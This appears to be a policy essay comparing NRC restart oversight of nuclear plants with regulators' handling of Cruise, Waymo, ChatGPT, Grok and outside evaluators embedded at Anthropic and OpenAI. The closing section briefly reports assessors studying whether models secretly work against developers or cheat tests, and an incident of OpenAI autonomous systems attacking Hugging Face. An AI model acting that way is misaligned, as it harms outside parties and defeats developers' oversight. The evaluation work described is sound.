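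A plant leaves Column 4 only after the NRC inspects the actions listed in a confirmatory action letter. Under the manual, staff are to make those actions "as clear and objective as possible" and to expect that real improvement will usually take more than several quarters. For up to two years afterwards, the regional office may give the plant more attention than its results would normally justify. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had needed a special order to get five years of assessments after restart.

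### Why the 2011 policy statement binds nobody

On 14 June 2011 the NRC published a policy statement saying that it expects everyone who carries out work it regulates to establish and maintain a healthy safety culture, covering security as well as safety. The NRC can penalize a company only for breaking a legal requirement, such as a regulation, an order or a condition of its licence. A policy statement explains what the agency wants and how it intends to use its powers, but it creates no new duty, so the NRC cannot penalize a company simply for failing to meet it.

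Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, mocked the statement for telling plant owners "how swell it would be" to have a positive safety culture without requiring one. He was right about its legal effect. Only the work environment part of safety culture has its own regulation, the ban on retaliation in 10 CFR 50.7. For the rest, the NRC must find another legal basis. It can do little more than persuade until a significant failure occurs, when it can use Criterion XVI, as it did at Davis-Besse, or include culture in an order.

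There was still a reasonable case against a binding rule. Researchers had no agreed definition of safety culture and no standard way to measure it. A rule might have required a certain survey score, which managers could have pursued for its own sake, or a set of procedures, which a company with a poor culture could have followed on paper.

In December 2010 the industry adopted its own monitoring system, in which a panel of managers at each plant, including the head of the employee concerns program, usually meets every quarter to look for early signs of trouble. In 2018 NRC staff judged the system effective. But managers are poorly placed to do this alone. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that managers almost always had a more favourable view of the culture than the people they managed, as the consultants had found at Davis-Besse.

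### Fort Calhoun and the other plants in Column 4

The next major use of Manual Chapter 0350 was at Fort Calhoun, a small one-reactor plant in Nebraska. Its owner, Omaha Public Power District, shut the reactor for refuelling in April 2011. In June the Missouri River flooded the site, and a fire broke out in the plant's electrical switchgear. The NRC gave the failures behind the fire a red rating and put the plant under the oversight of a special panel that December.

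The agency had already had a warning from two cases that McKenna recounts. Both licensees had substantive cross-cutting issues and entered Column 3 in 2008. Inspectors decided that the licensees had correctly identified the cultural causes of their problems, and chose not to evaluate culture themselves. Both plants were back in Column 3 in 2010. By 2011, one had fallen to Column 4 and the other, Fort Calhoun, was under Manual Chapter 0350.

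In 2012 the owner hired Exelon, the country's largest nuclear operator, to run the plant. NRC inspectors checked areas including the flood defences, electrical repairs, corrective action program and safety culture, and the agency approved restart in December 2013. The reactor ran for less than three years before its owner closed it permanently in October 2016 because other sources of electricity were cheaper. The closure is not evidence against the restart decision, but it limited how long the plant's performance after restart could be observed.

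Fort Calhoun was one of five plants whose safety culture the NRC assessed under Procedure 95003 between 2006 and 2023. The others were Palo Verde, Browns Ferry, Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim. McKenna's team noted that none of the five had since returned to Column 3 or 4, and took this as a sign that the full process, including the culture assessment, had led to lasting improvement.

Five plants are too few to provide strong evidence, and two of them had little time to relapse. Pilgrim closed in 2019, only months after leaving Column 4. If the five plants ran for a total of 30 years after their recoveries, and a plant with only superficial reforms had a 5% chance of relapsing each year, the chance of seeing no relapse would still be 0.95^30, or about 21%. As at Millstone, new managers and heavy spending may also explain the recoveries.

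The evidence on early warning is more discouraging. In every Column 4 case it reviewed, the team concluded that the plant had declined partly because the NRC did not get the company to act early on cultural weaknesses. At Browns Ferry, the agency had used every option its cross-cutting program allowed, but the plant did not improve lastingly. At Pilgrim, inspectors had noticed two patterns of cultural weakness, but the regional office decided that neither amounted to a substantive issue. The system therefore worked best at plants already in serious trouble, although the Commission had meant it to prevent such trouble.

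### Do culture scores predict safety?

A good score on a culture assessment helps justify a restart only if plants that score well go on to run more safely. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is the best-known American test of this. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC, and Koves for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. They used a survey of about 2,900 people at 63 sites, nearly every nuclear plant in the country. They averaged the answers at each site and compared these averages with measures of the plant's performance at the time of the survey and afterwards.

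Sites with better survey scores tended to perform better at the time. The link with later performance, which matters most for a restart, was less consistent. The study covered almost the whole industry, but 63 sites is still a small sample. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in performance between plants. The survey can therefore show that culture and performance are related without being much use for judging a particular plant. Comparing several parts of a survey with several performance measures will also produce a few significant correlations by chance.

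McKenna's team tested a different measure. It looked at plants in Column 1 and asked whether those with the most cross-cutting aspects were more likely to move to a worse column the next year:

| Aspects recorded in one year | Share of plants in a worse column the next year |
|---|---|
| Human performance: 14 or more | 42.4% |
| Human performance: fewer than 14 | 17.5% |
| Finding and fixing problems: six or more | 43.2% |
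| Finding and fixing problems: fewer than six | 17.0% |

Plants above either threshold, roughly the worst tenth, were about two and a half times as likely to decline as other plants. That is useful for deciding where to send inspectors, but it would be a poor basis for allowing or refusing a restart, because most plants above the thresholds did not decline and most declines happened at plants below them. Suppose a tenth of 1,000 yearly results were above the human-performance threshold. About 42 of those 100 would be followed by a decline, as would about 157 of the other 900, so the threshold would identify only about a fifth of the declines.

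These figures may also be a poor measure of culture. Inspectors assigned an aspect to about 80% of green findings every year, so a plant with more findings almost automatically had more aspects. The result may mostly show that plants with many small faults are more likely to have a serious one. The NRC also judged both sides of the comparison, so inspectors who distrusted a plant might have recorded more weaknesses there and looked harder for the findings that would move it to a worse column.

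An earlier NRC review, in 2014, found no correlation between having a substantive cross-cutting issue and a plant's position in the action matrix. The results are compatible because the later team counted aspects, while the 2014 team looked at a formal label that depended partly on the regional office's opinion of the company. But the label was what licensees heard about, and some kept theirs through several assessments without taking meaningful action.

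Serious events are too rare to show whether culture surveys predict them. Only five plants reached Column 4 or the Chapter 0350 process in the 15 years that McKenna's team studied. If a survey had put a tenth of plants on a warning list, and those plants really were five times as likely as the others to reach this stage, the list would have included about two of the five on average. A randomly drawn list would include at least two about 8% of the time, so even a very good survey could easily look no better than luck. Researchers therefore study unplanned shutdowns and inspection findings, which are common enough to analyze but may have different causes from a major accident.

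The direction of cause is also uncertain. Poor attitudes to safety can cause faults, but a year of breakdowns, overtime and hostile inspections can also make employees think worse of their managers. A shortage of money could produce both old equipment and resentful staff. Measuring culture before performance helps separate cause from effect, but not if the underlying problem lasts for years.

Repeating a survey at one site at least avoids comparing very different plants. EFCOG, an association of US Energy Department contractors, describes repeated surveys at a nuclear-waste contractor. Several groups of answers improved between 2017 and 2020, and analysts compared the changes with performance indicators. Two surveys can show whether attitudes and performance changed together, but they are unlikely to show which changed first.

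Most of this research also comes from plants in normal operation. Employees at a closed reactor know that a bad result may keep it closed and cost them their jobs, and some at Davis-Besse admitted feeling that pressure. Even a survey that predicted performance well at running plants might do worse during a shutdown. Assessors at a closed plant therefore have more reason to rely on direct observation, such as whether junior staff contradict their managers in meetings and what happens to a problem report after someone files it.

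### Less inspection after 2025

McKenna's team wanted the NRC to look at culture more often. One of its options was a routine 60-to-80-hour culture inspection at every plant every two or three years. Done every two years, this would have added at most 2% to the roughly 2,000 hours of routine inspection that a typical two-reactor site then received each year. In *Dispositioning of Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review Recommendations* (2023), Felts, who ran the NRC's reactor oversight division, declined to recommend this option because it appeared to go against the Commission's 2004 decision. Felts instead proposed broadening an existing procedure for following up on chilled work environments to cover the rest of safety culture.

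The NRC then came under pressure to inspect less. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to make oversight more efficient, and on 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed it to revise the oversight process to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". Two weeks later, Gavrilas (2025), then the agency's executive director for operations, proposed in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* that inspectors stop choosing among the 23 aspects and record only which of the three areas a finding belonged to.

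The staff argued that choosing an aspect was often subjective, because one fault could reflect several weaknesses, and that inspectors and companies spent too much time on the choice. The thresholds had also been very hard to reach since 2015, when the NRC began requiring six findings with the same aspect, or a large total in one area, for three assessments in a row. Over the next decade it identified only two cross-cutting issues. The old test of four findings would have identified 89 patterns worth examining, though half lasted only one assessment.

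Gavrilas suggested that the area totals were a better sign of cultural trouble, because plants had exceeded the limits for them 12 times since 2015 and the limits for single aspects only six times. But plants may have exceeded the area limits more often just because those limits were easier to reach. The simpler system also gives a company less detail, because a finding of a problem with "human performance" does not show which of 14 weaknesses to correct.

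Some in the industry wanted to abolish the program. Gavrilas advised against this because no other part of the oversight process tracked culture. Two commissioners opposed even the simplification. Wright (2025), in *Response Sheet*, agreed that the program was too subjective but wanted staff to find objective ways to evaluate culture before changing the program. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, valued the program for giving early signs of decline. The Commission approved the change in January 2026 and also asked staff to reconsider the thresholds or propose another objective test.

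The same decision stopped white findings from adding up to move a plant into Column 3, where inspectors independently judge whether culture contributed to its problems. No plant had reached Column 3 that way since 2015, which the staff took as a sign that the change would do little harm. Crowell replied that the old rule might be why none had. In May, NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) provided a partial substitute by adding guidance for following up a cultural problem found at a plant in Column 2.

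The Commission approved a larger cut on 25 March 2026. It accepted most of the changes that, together with earlier ones and a proposal on security, reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. At least two inspectors will still work full-time at each site. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, justified the cut by the industry's improvement. Events that could have led to core damage had fallen by about 60% in 25 years. Emergency shutdowns had fallen by about half, and findings worse than green by about 70%.

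The fall in emergency shutdowns is good evidence because shutdowns are easy to count. I find the drop in findings less convincing, since King acknowledged that changes to the NRC's thresholds explained part of it. All three figures are also averages across plants, so they cannot rule out another Davis-Besse.

Inspectors will also write up fewer findings of very low safety significance, known as green findings, as Morgan Lewis noted. This saves work, but those findings supplied most of the data on culture. Between 2015 and 2020, a change in how inspectors screened faults helped cut the number of green findings by almost 75%, while the thresholds for a cultural problem stayed the same. Unless the staff lower the thresholds this time, a plant could look healthier just because inspectors are recording fewer findings.

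### Palisades and the return of retired reactors

The NRC has been preparing for some closed reactors to return while reducing inspection at working ones. Palisades, in Michigan, shut in May 2022 for commercial reasons. Entergy sold it to Holtec, which planned to dismantle it but then decided to restart it. The owners of Three Mile Island Unit 1 and of Duane Arnold, in Iowa, also decided to restart reactors they had retired.

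None of these plants had to prove that a failed organization had recovered. Once a company certifies that a reactor has closed for good, the plant leaves the normal oversight process, as the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025) explains. The NRC oversees such restarts under Manual Chapter 2562, issued in April 2025, instead of Manual Chapter 0350.

A third chapter covers long shutdowns with purely technical causes. It began in 2011 as Chapter 0351, but people associated the number with 0350 and assumed the plants under it had been badly managed. The agency therefore renumbered it 0375, according to the NRC's *Implementation of the Reactor Oversight Process at Reactor Facilities* (2025). Companies evidently see Chapter 0350 as a disgrace, which gives them a reason to avoid it and to describe an organizational failure as a technical one.

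Restarting a retired reactor mainly requires restoring its licence, equipment and staff. At Palisades, inspections in 2024 found cracking in many of the steam generator tubes, which separate radioactive water from the steam that drives the turbine. These are mostly engineering problems, and the NRC can test the repairs.

Separate treatment is sensible because the NRC has no management failure to investigate. Duane Arnold showed no significant cultural weaknesses even when it was in Column 3 in 2013. But many of its people have since left, and Holtec had never operated a reactor before it took on Palisades. An organization that has not failed may not have been tested yet, and there is no record of whether a newly assembled workforce raises problems or how its managers respond.

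## AI companies that regulators have stopped, and what they showed to resume, 2023 to 2026

Regulators have stopped several AI products since 2023 but have rarely made a company prove that its organization, as well as its product, was fit to continue. The closest parallel to Millstone and Davis-Besse is Cruise, a driverless taxi developer controlled by General Motors (GM). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise in October 2023, partly because it thought Cruise had misrepresented a crash.

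### The crash and what Cruise told the DMV

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. She suffered serious injuries.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV later said the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop, and it did not receive the rest until 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the full video. The rest of the footage mattered because even a good driver might hit someone thrown in front of the car, but would not drive on with the person trapped underneath.

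On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to offer driverless rides to the public and to test cars without a driver. Auto Dealer Today's *California DMV Suspends Cruise Permits* (2023) reports two grounds for the suspension, that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second ground resembles the item on accurate reporting in the Davis-Besse restart checklist.

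The suspension had "no set time", according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, and the DMV told the company what it had to do to get its permits back, as Motor Authority reported. The announcement did not list those steps, so outsiders had no checklist like the one for Davis-Besse to judge the company's progress.

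Within days, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. By late January, nine senior people had left and the company had cut 24% of its staff, according to CarScoops.

### Two reviews that the company commissioned

Cruise needed to explain how its car had behaved and how the company had dealt with regulators and the press. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings. Cruise published the results in January 2024. Exponent had also written the report on the Davis-Besse corrosion that led to the dispute between FirstEnergy and the NRC in 2007.

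Exponent found that the car's software had wrongly registered a side collision, and the car was programmed to move out of traffic after a minor one. A camera had briefly picked up the woman's legs, but the software did not recognize or track them as part of a person. Cruise had already recalled 950 cars in November to change how they responded after a collision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, does not normally approve a recall remedy in advance, so Cruise itself judged that this one worked.

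Cruise said Quinn Emanuel's lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 internal documents. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, uncoordinated internal processes and an "us versus them" attitude to government officials. They also thought the company had fundamentally misunderstood what regulators required.

The lawyers found that Cruise staff had intended to let officials draw their own conclusions from the video. When internet problems interrupted the video in some meetings, nobody from Cruise told the officials that the car had pulled over and dragged the woman, as SFist (2024) reported. Some employees knew about the dragging and did not pass it on, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The company also failed to gather information from key witnesses and disbanded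 its response team soon after the crash.

These are organizational causes of the kind that FirstEnergy had to find at Davis-Besse, and Quinn Emanuel's account was severe enough to embarrass its client. The firm's independence is less clear. *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning* (Insurance Journal, 2024) reports that GM and Cruise hired it, and *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that Cruise paid. Nothing on the public record suggests that the DMV approved either firm, sat in on its work or received its findings at the same time as the client. The NRC had required all three in some form at Millstone.

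GM controlled Cruise and was a client of the same law firm, which may also have shaped what the lawyers examined. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) pointed out that the lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's, and almost nothing about dealings between the two companies. An investigator who looks only at the subsidiary cannot rule out that pressure from the parent contributed to its mistakes. At Millstone, by contrast, several reviews had traced the trouble to top management.

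The reviews also only identified the problems. Cruise accepted the findings and replaced many of its leaders, but no outside firm publicly tested whether the new managers were more open with regulators or whether employees would now correct a misleading account. Davis-Besse was at about the same stage in the summer of 2003, more than six months before its restart.

### What Cruise later admitted

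Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence "reviewed to date" did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees meant to mislead regulators. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were both investigating by then, according to Fortune (2024). Three settlements followed during 2024:

| Month | Authority | Cruise's penalty | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides | $112,500 | |
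| September | NHTSA | $1.5 million | A plan for reporting crashes properly; extra reporting and regular meetings for at least two years |
| November | Federal prosecutors in San Francisco | $500,000 | A three-year agreement to defer prosecution; a safety compliance program; annual reports |

In the November settlement, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report to influence a federal investigation. The report, which Cruise filed the day after the crash, left out the dragging. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, but does not flatly contradict it, because the lawyers had allowed for further evidence and a company may admit to something in a settlement to avoid a trial. But prosecutors, unlike the law firm, could compel people to testify. A regulator that relied on the law firm's review to decide whether to trust Cruise would have judged the company too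 favourably.

The federal conditions addressed Cruise as an organization, at least in its dealings with regulators. NHTSA required a plan for better reporting, and prosecutors required a compliance program. Both relied mainly on Cruise's own reports of its progress, much as the NRC had relied on Northeast Utilities' promises before 1996. The settlements did not restore any permits, because that decision remained with California.

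### Why nobody decided whether Cruise was fit to return

Cruise resumed gradually, starting with human-driven cars in Phoenix in the spring of 2024. It later tested there and in Texas with safety drivers. In September it announced a return to the San Francisco area with a few cars, also with people at the wheel. It had never lost its permit for this kind of testing.

On 10 December 2024, GM said it would stop funding Cruise, its robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. It moved the engineers to driver assistance for ordinary cars. According to a California State Assembly paper with figures up to November 2025, Cruise had lost both its deployment and driverless testing permits and had not regained either.

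The DMV therefore never had to say what evidence of a reformed organization it would accept.

The suspension probably contributed to the closure, because it stopped all of Cruise's driverless business in California for more than a year while a competitor, Waymo, expanded. Northeast Utilities could expect Millstone Unit 3 to earn money for decades once the NRC let it restart, so the company had good reason to pay for hundreds of thousands of hours of checking. A young company that loses money even when its cars are running has less reason to pay, and its parent may give up before the verification is finished. That doesn't justify letting an unsafe company continue, but a regulator planning a long recovery needs to ask who will pay for it.

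### Waymo and the construction zones

The DMV had a different problem with Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, because Waymo's cars kept making the same kind of mistake after the company had reported fixing it.

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee started reviewing these events on 20 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In May, after similar events in the San Francisco area, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. It recalled thousands of cars in June for a software fix and began returning to freeways on 29 July, first in Phoenix, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported.

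The fix did not prevent further incidents. Waymo counted eight involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In one, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. Another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

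The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into places where people were working. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the agency stressed that this had happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Waymo says none of the freeway incidents caused a collision or an injury. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not require.

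To return to California freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) gives the fullest account of these conditions. The DMV itself will review the company's corrections and make the decision. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it has set no timetable. On 20 November Waymo announced a new recall of all 4,488 of its cars for the freeway problem. By the end of the month it still had no permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways instead.

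The DMV has publicly asked only for evidence of how the cars drive. Its published conditions don't require an outside verifier or an explanation of why Waymo thought in July that the cars were ready.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the organization out of the review. The DMV did not accuse Waymo of misleading it, and the company paused more of its service than the agency demanded. Engineers can define the failure in advance and test for it, as they could with the high-pressure injection pumps at Davis-Besse. Waymo also calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That average doesn't show whether the cars are safe around road crews, but it is some evidence that the company is generally competent.

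Even so, a fault that returns after a company reports fixing it is evidence about how the company tests its fixes, and construction zones may not be the only example. In November NHTSA began examining whether a late-2025 software update had failed to keep Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

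The two problems may be unrelated, because road closures vary widely and a fix for a closed ramp could fail for a closed lane. But NRC inspectors who saw the same pattern at a reactor would have wanted to examine its corrective action program. An outside reviewer could do the same at Waymo by sampling faults the company had marked as fixed, reading the tests behind each decision, and checking whether the fault had come back.

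### How much driving would show that the fix works

The DMV also has to decide how much evidence is enough. Waymo's 11 incidents happened in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, or roughly one every four days. If the next fix had no effect, and the cars drove as much as before and incidents were independent, the chance of going 11 days without another incident would be about e^(−11 × 11/40), or 5%. Another incident would therefore probably soon show that the fix was useless.

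A partial fix is much harder to detect. If it prevented four out of five incidents, Waymo would still have about a 55% chance of a clean record over 11 days. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 55 days. These figures are too optimistic, because three cars that follow one another into the same closure are not three independent pieces of evidence.

Waymo cannot do this driving in California without people at the wheel. It is still testing on freeways with trained specialists, who can take over when a car is about to enter a closure and record what happened. But with fewer cars, collecting the same evidence will take longer. Simulations and staged closures can provide some of it, but the company will tend to stage the closures it has already thought of. The DMV could ask someone else to design some of the tests and keep them secret until the day they are run, for the same reason that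 Millstone's systems were partly chosen by lot.

Waymo can wait for this evidence more easily than Cruise could. Its restriction is narrower, so it still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets and keeps earning while it works on the fix. The DMV therefore has less leverage to inspect anything Waymo might not want to show it, including how the company decides that a fix is finished.

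### Chatbots restored on the company's word

Governments have blocked chatbots and let them back within weeks, with much less evidence than US nuclear restarts required. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages.

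In April the authority published a list of requirements for OpenAI, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI wrote a fuller privacy notice, added a form for people who did not want it to train on their data, and asked users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. The authority could see these changes on OpenAI's website, so it did not need a verifier for them, but it could not easily check what OpenAI did with the forms. OpenAI said it was not yet technically possible to correct the model's false statements about people.

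The authority welcomed the changes but kept investigating until December 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI challenged the fine. The decision to let ChatGPT back therefore depended mostly on whether OpenAI had met a short list of demands, and not on how the company had come to launch the product without meeting them.

Southeast Asian governments moved even faster with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X said it had added safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X sent the government a letter describing its measures. Indonesia called the return conditional and said it could block Grok again.

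A regulator can easily check an image generator by trying to misuse it. If the safeguards let through one forbidden request in 100, 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. But if they let through one in 10,000, the same test would have only about a 3% chance of finding a failure, while a million such requests from the public would produce about 100 forbidden images. Watching for complaints after the product returns is therefore at least as important as testing it beforehand, and a government that can block the service again within a day can take more risk in letting it resume.

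Neither government required an outside review, before allowing the return, of why xAI had released the feature in that condition, who had approved it, or whether employees had warned against it. The letter to Indonesia was a promise about the product from the companies that had misjudged the feature's release.

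## Whether outside verifiers could show a frontier AI developer fit to resume

As of early December 2026, no government had halted a *frontier AI developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, for organizational failures. In the nearest case, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June. Anthropic then disabled both for all customers, as DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026). The government cited national security, and its order drew wide criticism, according to AFP's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026). The dispute was about access to the models, so it set no precedent for judging a company's management. Anthropic released newer versions of both in November.

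Other US interventions that summer also concerned model releases. An executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before launch, as Cameron explained in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). The scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

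Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration nonetheless asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that by July the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Officials evidently don't need much formal power to restrain a developer, but an informal request comes with no published reasons and no conditions for lifting it.

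Anthropic has also slowed itself down. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed a delay in training in November. Unlike a company that stops voluntarily, one under a government order would have to convince someone else before it could start again. The work of the outsiders now inside Anthropic and OpenAI gives the best idea of how it might do so.

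### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could report incidents and check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

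Anthropic chose METR. It cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

METR had already spent more than eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 people and took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours of work, compared with the 160,000 or so hours Sargent & Lundy spent on Millstone Unit 3. METR's question was much narrower, but checking a whole company would take far more people than METR used.

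In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Readers cannot judge the estimate for themselves because, as METR discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

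The same work showed that what Anthropic told the public differed from what it believed. In August, the company's public risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the company might plausibly be above two overall. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

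The numerical difference is tiny and well inside METR's uncertainty, but the wording mattered because it made the company sound surer than it was about how fast its research was accelerating. Nobody reading only the public version could have found the discrepancy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

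METR had criticized Anthropic before. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but judged that the company's evidence did not establish this. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

These reviews partly answer Gyges, who argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority that the company could not revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a shared building that hosts some of them, but it has shown that it will contradict Anthropic in public. The objections about size and authority still stand.

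Anthropic is also bringing in the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better. Connecticut's advisory council had made much the same complaint about the engineers at Millstone.

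### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it examines | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports from a team of six over four months |
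| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | An assessment whose priorities METR sets; a second, on monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A report after a six-week pilot |

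Transluce has described its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see the models' raw written reasoning. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on each request for more access. It also receives the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information.

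Transluce takes no payment and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about internal-only models. It gives its full findings only to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is part of the organization Transluce is assessing.

That limit on publication covers an important part of the risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious harm inside a company long before it is released. Its example is an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before development reached the final version, which is the one outsiders usually test.

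Access to employees is the biggest difference from Little Harbor, whose team could speak to anyone at Millstone. At OpenAI, if someone the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the arrangements to deepen.

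Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined. Mowshowitz, who quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the program but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. The rule is tolerable for technical findings, because Apollo can usually test a claim about a model. But it would severely hinder an inquiry into retaliation, where an employee's account may be the only evidence.

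OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). This delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding about managers, because publishing it would not help anyone break into a system.

### Laws and proposals

Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Until then, outside checks on a whole company in the United States depend mostly on the company's consent. Several developers have pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but each negotiates its own terms.

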